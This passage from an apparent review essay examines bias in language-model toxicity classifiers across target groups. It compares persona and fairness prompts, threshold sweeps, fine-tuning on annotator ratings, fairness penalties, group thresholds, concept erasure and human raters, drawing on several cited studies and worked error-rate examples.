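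Robbani also used activation patching, which copies internal states from one group's prompt into another's, to test whether the predictions would shift to match. He patched a layer chosen in advance for each of the six pairs of traits. The effect remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests only for race combined with political ideology, although the internal map for that pair was among the least accurate. A model can therefore represent the differences between groups quite well without using them in its answers.

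These patching experiments cover one small model, and the result for survey answers may not hold for toxicity. Occhipinti and colleagues showed that personas can change offensiveness ratings considerably. But Robbani's study weakens a common argument for persona prompts, that models were trained on a lot of text by and about each group and a persona lets the classifier use that knowledge. Even if the model has the knowledge, the persona may change labels in some other way, such as by shifting the flagging threshold.

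In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found a similar gap between the information inside models and their answers when six open models judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, could tell the two kinds of text apart well, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, which moving a threshold can't fix.

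Laubrock's other main test is more encouraging. Several base models were poor at classifying negated statements as true or false, although probes could read the correct answer from their internal states almost perfectly. The versions with further training were much more accurate. Poor answers therefore don't prove that a model lacks the relevant information.

Researchers could use probes in the same way for toxicity. If a probe of a model's internal states separated toxic from harmless texts about women as well as it did for other groups, but the model's answers were less accurate for texts about women, a better prompt might help. If the probe also did worse on texts about women, a prompt that added no information would probably do little.

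### A sequence of tests

An operator can find out whether a prompt reduces a disparity without access to the model's internal states. The tests below rule out different explanations for a smaller gap, starting with the test that is easiest to run.

| Test | Evidence of mitigation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure both error rates for every group | Gaps shrink and no group's errors rise | Misses rise, or another group's errors do |
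| Sweep the threshold | Fewer false positives for the worst-served group at the same miss rate | Same trade-off between errors as before |
| Compare with a neutral prompt that has the same overall flag rate | Smaller gaps than with the neutral prompt | Similar gaps with both prompts |
| Paraphrase the prompt | Similar effect with most wordings | Effect depends on one wording |
| Use unseen identity-swap items | Verdicts differ less between groups and are more often correct | No improvement, or equal but wrong verdicts |
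| Remove the prompt | The old gap returns | The gap stays small |

A threshold sweep recalculates the false-positive and miss rates at many cut-offs, with and without the new prompt. In the worked example, the prompt that improved separation reduced false positives for group B from 30.9% to 21.2% while misses stayed at 15.9%. The prompt that only raised the threshold would give the same pairs of error rates as the original prompt at a different cut-off.

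Sweeps work best with the model's token probabilities. If these aren't available, an operator can use the confidence scores the model writes, but their quality varies. In Wang and Song's test, the probability that a correct verdict had a higher confidence score than an incorrect one was 0.93 for GLM and 0.90 for DeepSeek, but only 0.78 for MiniMax.

The neutral prompt is the most important control because it shows how much flagging fewer or more texts would change the disparity by itself. It might read "Flag only clear cases" and should not mention groups or fairness. The operator adjusts its wording on a separate set of texts until it flags the same overall share as the fairness prompt. An operator with access to scores can instead move the original prompt's cut-off until the shares match.

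In the worked example, where 10% of texts are toxic, the original prompt flags 29% of all texts and the prompt with better separation flags 25%. A neutral prompt that also flagged 25% would leave a false-positive gap of 13.2 points and miss 20% of toxic texts. The better prompt leaves a gap of 5.3 points and misses 15.9%, so its benefit goes beyond flagging fewer texts. If both prompts had left a gap of about 13 points, the operator could attribute the change to the threshold.

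Tests should include paraphrases of both the neutral prompt and the fairness prompt, since rewording either can change the results. Debevc and colleagues estimated how much the average probability of hate varied with the phrasing of the instruction. The standard deviation was 0.22 for the smallest Gemma model and between 0.06 and 0.10 for the other seven models. If a fairness prompt's effect is smaller than the differences between its paraphrases, the results are not evidence of a reliable benefit.

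The identity-swap items should be sentences that weren't used to write or choose the prompt. They should include groups that the prompt doesn't name, because a list of protected groups can make a model neglect groups that aren't on the list. The test also needs harmless sentences, and researchers have to check accuracy as well as consistency, because a classifier that flags nothing gives every group the same verdict.

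An operator can check whether the prompt caused the change by removing it and measuring the gap again. Companies sometimes update their models without changing the name, so a gap can shrink between two tests for reasons unrelated to the prompt. If the gap stays small without the prompt, something else probably caused the change. If the gap returns, the prompt was probably the cause, but this doesn't show whether it reduced the disparity or only hid it, since either effect should disappear when the prompt is removed.

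Few prompts have gone through such a sequence. Badhe and Tiwari come closer than most, because they also tested their playbook on models that weren't used to write it. On the model it was written for, the playbook reduced false positives and raised F1 for hate speech from 72.0% to 77.4%. That gain could come partly from flagging less, and the paper doesn't report misses for each group. Comparing the playbook with a neutral prompt that has the same flag rate would show how much of the gain came from the playbook's rules.

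### When a threshold change is still worth having

A prompt that only raises the threshold can still help if the classifier was flagging too much. In the worked example, the false-positive rate falls by 24 points for texts about group B and by 14 points for texts about group A. People who write harmless posts about group B benefit most, even though the ratio between the two rates gets worse.

Whether the higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how common toxic texts are and how much harm each kind of error does. If there are 1,000 texts about each group and 10% are toxic, the higher threshold prevents about 340 false positives and adds about 68 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss does less than five times as much harm as a false positive. If 30% are toxic, it prevents about 264 false positives and adds about 205 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 1.3 times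 as much harm.

The two errors harm different people, and no formula can determine how to weigh those harms. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) calls the right threshold in moderation "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant". An operator might accept more misses for mild insults but not for threats, or raise the threshold for automatic removal while still sending borderline posts to a human reviewer.

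If the operator only needs to change the threshold, moving it directly is usually better than adding a persona or a fairness instruction. It is cheaper, has a more predictable effect, and avoids giving the impression that the classifier has become better at judging texts about the group on which it performed worst.

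## Fine-tuning, group thresholds and human raters

A prompt changes neither a model's weights nor the gold labels that researchers compare its answers with. Other remedies change one of these, or the rule that turns a score into a decision. They need different data, and each suits a different disparity:

| Remedy | Data it needs | Disparity it can reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on individual ratings | Many ratings from each known annotator | Poor match with some annotators | Collecting the ratings |
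| Fairness penalty in training | Gold labels and the group for each training text | Gap in the error rate that the penalty measures | Training, and often more errors of the other kind |
| Separate thresholds | Scores, gold labels and the group for every new text | Scores that are too high or too low for one group | Openly different treatment |
| Edits to internal activations | Access to the model and group labels | Decisions that depend on a group's name | Loss of useful information |
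| Raters from affected groups | Willing participants from each group | Gold labels that leave out a group's judgment | Pay, time and exposure to abuse |

### Learning from individual annotators

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. If each example records who gave the rating, the model can learn to predict how a particular person would label a text. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model learns this from people's demographics or from their own past ratings. It combined five datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness data, for a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people.

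Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with the annotator's ID number; and the text with both the demographic details and the ID number. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds.

Demographics improved the model's predictions of how annotators from its training data would rate new texts, but the annotators' ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers brought no further gain. For annotators who were not in the training data, neither made more than a negligible difference.

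Orlikowski and colleagues found that the model had mostly learned to recognise individual annotators by their demographics. If it had learned how Black women tend to rate comments, it should also have predicted the ratings of new Black women better. The offensiveness annotators include 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Black non-binary person aged 18 to 24 with a high-school education or less, so that profile identifies a single person. Demographics helped mainly with annotators who had unique profiles, and gave no consistent gain for those with common ones.

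A platform could use this method to predict how a fixed panel would judge new posts. For example, if 50 Muslim raters each labelled several hundred posts, the platform could then predict all 50 votes on every new post. How well those votes represent other Muslims would depend on who is on the panel. Most of the cost is in the ratings, since a run took only between half an hour and seven and a half hours on one graphics processor.

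### When demographic information helps

Other studies had reported clear benefits from using annotators' demographics. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) looked for the conditions that determine whether they help. They randomly split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into training and test sets 1,400 times, always testing on comments and annotators that were not in the training set. For each split, they trained a small classifier with and without the demographics and compared the AUCs.

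Annotator demographics improved predictions more when annotators mostly agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments. Consistent labels make a group's tendencies easier to learn, and those tendencies matter only when the text is ambiguous. The benefit was also larger with more training data, an "unclear" label between hateful and harmless, and test profiles that also appeared in training. In one favourable train-test split, adding demographics raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.660, while shuffling them among annotators lowered it to 0.645. In an unfavourable split, the AUC stayed at about 0.92. A statistical model with disagreement in both sets, training size and shared profiles explained only 19% of the variation in the benefit, so these conditions only roughly predict it.

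The method mattered as well. This table shows how much demographics changed the AUC, in hundredths:

| Method | Measuring Hate Speech, new annotators | POPQUORN, familiar annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, Llama 2 7B | −2.2 | −6.9 |
| Prompt only, Mistral 7B | +1.8 | −8.1 |
| Prompt only, Qwen2 7B | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.6 | +7.5 |
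| Fine-tuned BERTweet with a gated correction | +0.3 | +4.2 |

The gated correction is Cai and Zafarani's own design. A classifier first scores the text alone, and a second component adjusts that score for the annotator's demographics:

z = z_text + α × r, with α = σ((u − τ) / T)

Here z_text is the text-only score, r is the demographic correction, and u measures the classifier's uncertainty from 0 to 1. The function σ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1, τ sets the level of uncertainty at which the gate α opens, and T sets how sharply it opens. With the settings for BERTweet on the hate speech corpus (τ = 0.55, T = 0.08), a text-only probability of 95% gives a gate of about 0.04, so the correction has almost no effect. At 50%, the gate is above 0.99. The correction helped most on disputed comments and could do harm on comments everyone agreed on. But removing the gate raised the AUC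 from 0.874 to 0.875, so most of the benefit came from the separate correction.

The larger gains on POPQUORN are weak evidence that the models learned about groups. The same people provided its training and test ratings, so a model could again have identified individual annotators from their profiles. With new annotators, fine-tuning raised AUC by at most 0.006. Neither study measured whether the gap in errors between target groups changed.

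### Training with a fairness penalty

To reduce a gap between target groups, developers can include the gap in what training minimises. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood and colleagues compared their fairness instructions with this approach. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

L = L_CE + λ × D

L_CE is the ordinary loss for wrong predictions. D measures the difference in scores between harmless texts about one group and harmless texts about a comparison group, and λ sets the weight of this difference.

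Suppose, for simplicity, that D is the difference between the two average scores. One version of a classifier has an ordinary loss of 0.30 and gives harmless texts an average score of 0.35 if they are about Muslims and 0.15 if they are about Christians, so D is 0.20. A second version has an ordinary loss of 0.33, but its D is only 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the total losses are 0.40 and 0.355, so training favors the second version, which scores the two groups more evenly. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.32 and 0.335, so training favors the first, which is more accurate. Atwood and colleagues instead used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the whole distributions of scores.

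They applied the penalty to a small classifier trained on PaLM 2's internal activations. Without the penalty, this classifier flagged harmless comments about Muslims 2.24 times as often as those about Christians, compared with 1.89 times for the prompted model. The penalty narrowed the gap between the two groups with little loss of AUC. The researchers could also vary λ to choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, which a prompt does not allow.

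An operator who sees only a model's label probabilities can train a separate correction instead. Its loss is KL(corrected, original) + λ × D, where KL measures how far the corrected predictions differ from the original ones. The correction is added to the log-odds of "toxic", so a correction of −0.9 changes log-odds of 0.4 to −0.5 and lowers the probability from 60% to 38%. A correction trained on a smaller PaLM 2 model also narrowed the gap in a larger one, but AUC fell more.

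Both versions need group labels for the training texts, but not for new ones. The training set had about 405,000 comments, far more than most operators could label themselves. The penalty covers only harmless texts, so it doesn't prevent misses from rising for a group. Developers could add a second penalty for toxic texts, but Atwood and colleagues didn't test one or compare miss rates.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small older model, on 160,000 comments. One version of the training gave more weight to rare combinations of group and label. With this weighting, the AUC for separating harmless comments about gay and lesbian people from toxic comments on other subjects (BPSN) rose from 0.80 to 0.92. But the AUC for separating toxic comments about white people from harmless comments on other subjects (BNSP)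 fell from 0.95 to 0.83. The AUC within each group hardly changed, so the training had shifted groups' scores relative to other comments without making the classifier much better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same group.

Reweighting also produced some false positives with very high scores. The reweighted classifier scored 4.3% of the harmless comments about gay and lesbian people above 0.99, while the ordinary classifier scored none that high. The 4.3% is only about four comments, but a platform that automatically removes posts scoring above 0.99 would have deleted them after switching to the reweighted classifier.

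Developers can also train on copies of their data with the identity terms swapped. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that, on a template test, models trained this way treated age groups as evenly as the original did, but treated groups in every other category less evenly.

### Separate thresholds for target groups

An operator can set a different cut-off for each target group without retraining the model, an approach that goes back to Hardt and colleagues. This works only for a particular kind of error in the scores.

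The table uses the same two groups as before, with normally distributed scores. Harmless texts average 0 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and toxic texts about A average 2. The table compares two cases, with toxic texts about B averaging 2 in one and 2.5 in the other. Each cell shows false positives followed by misses.

| | Group A, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
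| Toxic texts about B average 2 | 15.9% / 15.9% | 30.9% / 15.9% | 15.9% / 30.9% |
| Toxic texts about B average 2.5 | 15.9% / 15.9% | 30.9% / 6.7% | 15.9% / 15.9% |

A separate threshold for group B removes the disparity completely if all scores for that group are 0.5 too high. If the classifier is instead worse at separating toxic from harmless texts for group B, the threshold only replaces the gap in false positives with an equally large gap in missed toxic texts.

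Surana tried separate thresholds on the ordinary DistilBERT classifier. The gap in total errors between comments about white people and the background fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points. For comments about Muslims, it grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points, a difference of only about five comments. Surana's explanation is that most harmless comments already scored low, while a few scored too high for any threshold to separate them from toxic ones.

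The main objection to this remedy is that it deliberately treats groups differently. A sentence with a score of 1.2 would be removed if it named group A but left up if it named group B. People in group B could reasonably ask why they must tolerate more hostility than others.

Defenders of separate thresholds can answer that texts with equal scores may not be equally hateful. If the classifier adds 0.5 to the score of every text about Muslims, a single threshold holds those texts to a stricter standard, and a separate threshold corrects the error. This answer is persuasive only if reliable labels show that the scores are wrong. It fails in the first row of the table, where group B has fewer false positives but its targets face twice as many misses.

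Group thresholds are also hard to apply in practice. The system must identify the group in every new text and decide what to do when a text names several. Someone posting abuse could avoid removal by mentioning a group with a high threshold. Thresholds based on the author's group would require the platform to infer each author's demographic group, which carries its own risks.

### Editing internal activations

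Operators with access to a model's weights can also alter its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Concept erasure is meant to remove information about a trait from the activations so that a classifier can't use it. A simple version finds the average difference between activations for two groups and subtracts it.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses a more thorough method, reshaping the activations until the groups' distributions nearly match. When a classifier predicted people's occupations from short biographies, erasing gender cut the typical gap in recall between women and men from 0.164 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Erasing race before classifying tweets reduced the equivalent gap by race from 0.156 to 0.094 and accuracy from 76% to 71%.

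These tasks aren't toxicity classification. Saillenfest also erased religion from representations of online comments, but the main fairness comparison covers only the biographies and tweets. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) concerns toxicity, but its method edits activations to change what a model writes, not how it classifies other people's texts. The evidence for internal edits in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* comes from hiring decisions.

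Results from hiring may not apply to moderation. An employer can ignore an applicant's religion, but a moderator who enforces a rule against attacks on protected groups has to know whether a text attacks one. An edit that hid only which group a sentence names could make verdicts more consistent across groups. If it also hid that the sentence names a group at all, the classifier might no longer distinguish "Women are just so sickening" from "Mondays are just so sickening".

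### Recruiting raters from affected groups

Penalties and thresholds rely on gold labels. If the annotators misread a dialect or overlooked an insult, these methods help the classifier repeat the mistake more evenly across groups. Raters from the affected group can correct the labels, provided the dataset records their ratings separately instead of combining all ratings by majority vote.

For *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 non-binary people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Those who gave their own opinions received $1.40 for rating 24 comments, or about six cents a rating. This produced 15 ratings for each of 120 comments, for roughly $106 in pay. An existing dataset had about 55 ratings per comment from women and from men.

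Because the pay was low, the shortage of participants was a tighter constraint than cost. Each additional criterion, such as race or country, shrinks the pool. Larger projects become expensive, since 50 ratings for each of 10,000 comments would cost about $29,000 per group at the same rate. The raters would also have to read a great deal of abuse aimed at people like themselves.

Sending only uncertain cases to human reviewers is cheaper, but it can leave a disparity in place. When Surana set aside the 30% of comments the ordinary classifier was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.4% to 0.75%. The error rate for comments about white people was still 11 points above the background, because the classifier had made many of those errors with confidence.

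### When a model estimates a group's view better than people do

Amin and colleagues argue that a language model can sometimes replace these raters, and do better than a few of them. They ask the model what percentage of the group would find a comment toxic, instead of asking it to play a member of the group, as a persona prompt does. This is easier because the model has to estimate only an average and not how individuals differ.

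They break down the expected squared error of an average of k estimates as follows:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

μ is the bias that the estimates share, V is how much they vary, and γ is the correlation between their remaining errors. Adding more estimates shrinks only the last term.

Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. One randomly chosen woman's yes-or-no answer is an unbiased estimate of that share, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always answers 40% is 20 points off, for a squared error of 0.04. Averaging the answers of six women gives the same expected squared error, since 0.24 / 6 = 0.04. If 95% of women would call the comment toxic, the variance is only 0.0475, and the average of two women's answers is expected to be more accurate than a model that is 20 points off. The model's advantage is therefore largest on comments that divide the group.

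In tests on the 120 comments, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average rating from three to five women. Amin and colleagues expect models to do well when a group is large or varied, when there is money for only a few raters, or when the available raters come from outside the group. They expect human raters to do better for small, specific and cohesive groups, and for groups that appear rarely or mainly as stereotypes in training data.

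Many of the groups that matter most in moderation fall into the second category or remain untested. The models' errors for non-binary people were somewhat larger than for women and men but still smaller than those of individual raters. However, the reference values for non-binary people are less certain. If the true share is 60%, the standard error is about 13 points with 15 ratings and 7 points with 55.

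On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, models generally estimated Black raters' views less accurately than white raters'. Errors also grew in all 16 models as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. The experiments had no human baseline for these estimates, so it is unclear whether people would have done better. They also did not include religious groups, gay people or immigrants.

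More reasoning did not reliably help. Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, because the comment did not target them. The actual figure was 89%. The model relied on whom the comment targeted instead of predicting how people would react.

A model can also have a low average error and still miss differences between groups. If 60% of women and 50% of men object to a comment, a model that answers 55% for both is five points off for each group but detects no difference. Amin and colleagues therefore measured how well estimated differences between groups correlated with the real ones across comments. For the difference between men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for human raters who judged their own group's view, but only 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning. GPT-5.1 with low or moderate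 reasoning did about as well as the humans. For the difference between women and men, its best correlation was 0.34, against 0.27 for the human raters, a gap that could be due to chance.

The models are therefore more useful for estimating a group's average rating of each comment in a large set than for finding where groups disagree. Amin and colleagues recommend regular human checks, and add that some decisions need the participation of the people affected, however accurate the estimates are. A platform would still have to recruit Black, Muslim or non-binary raters for these checks, but they could rate a sample instead of every comment.
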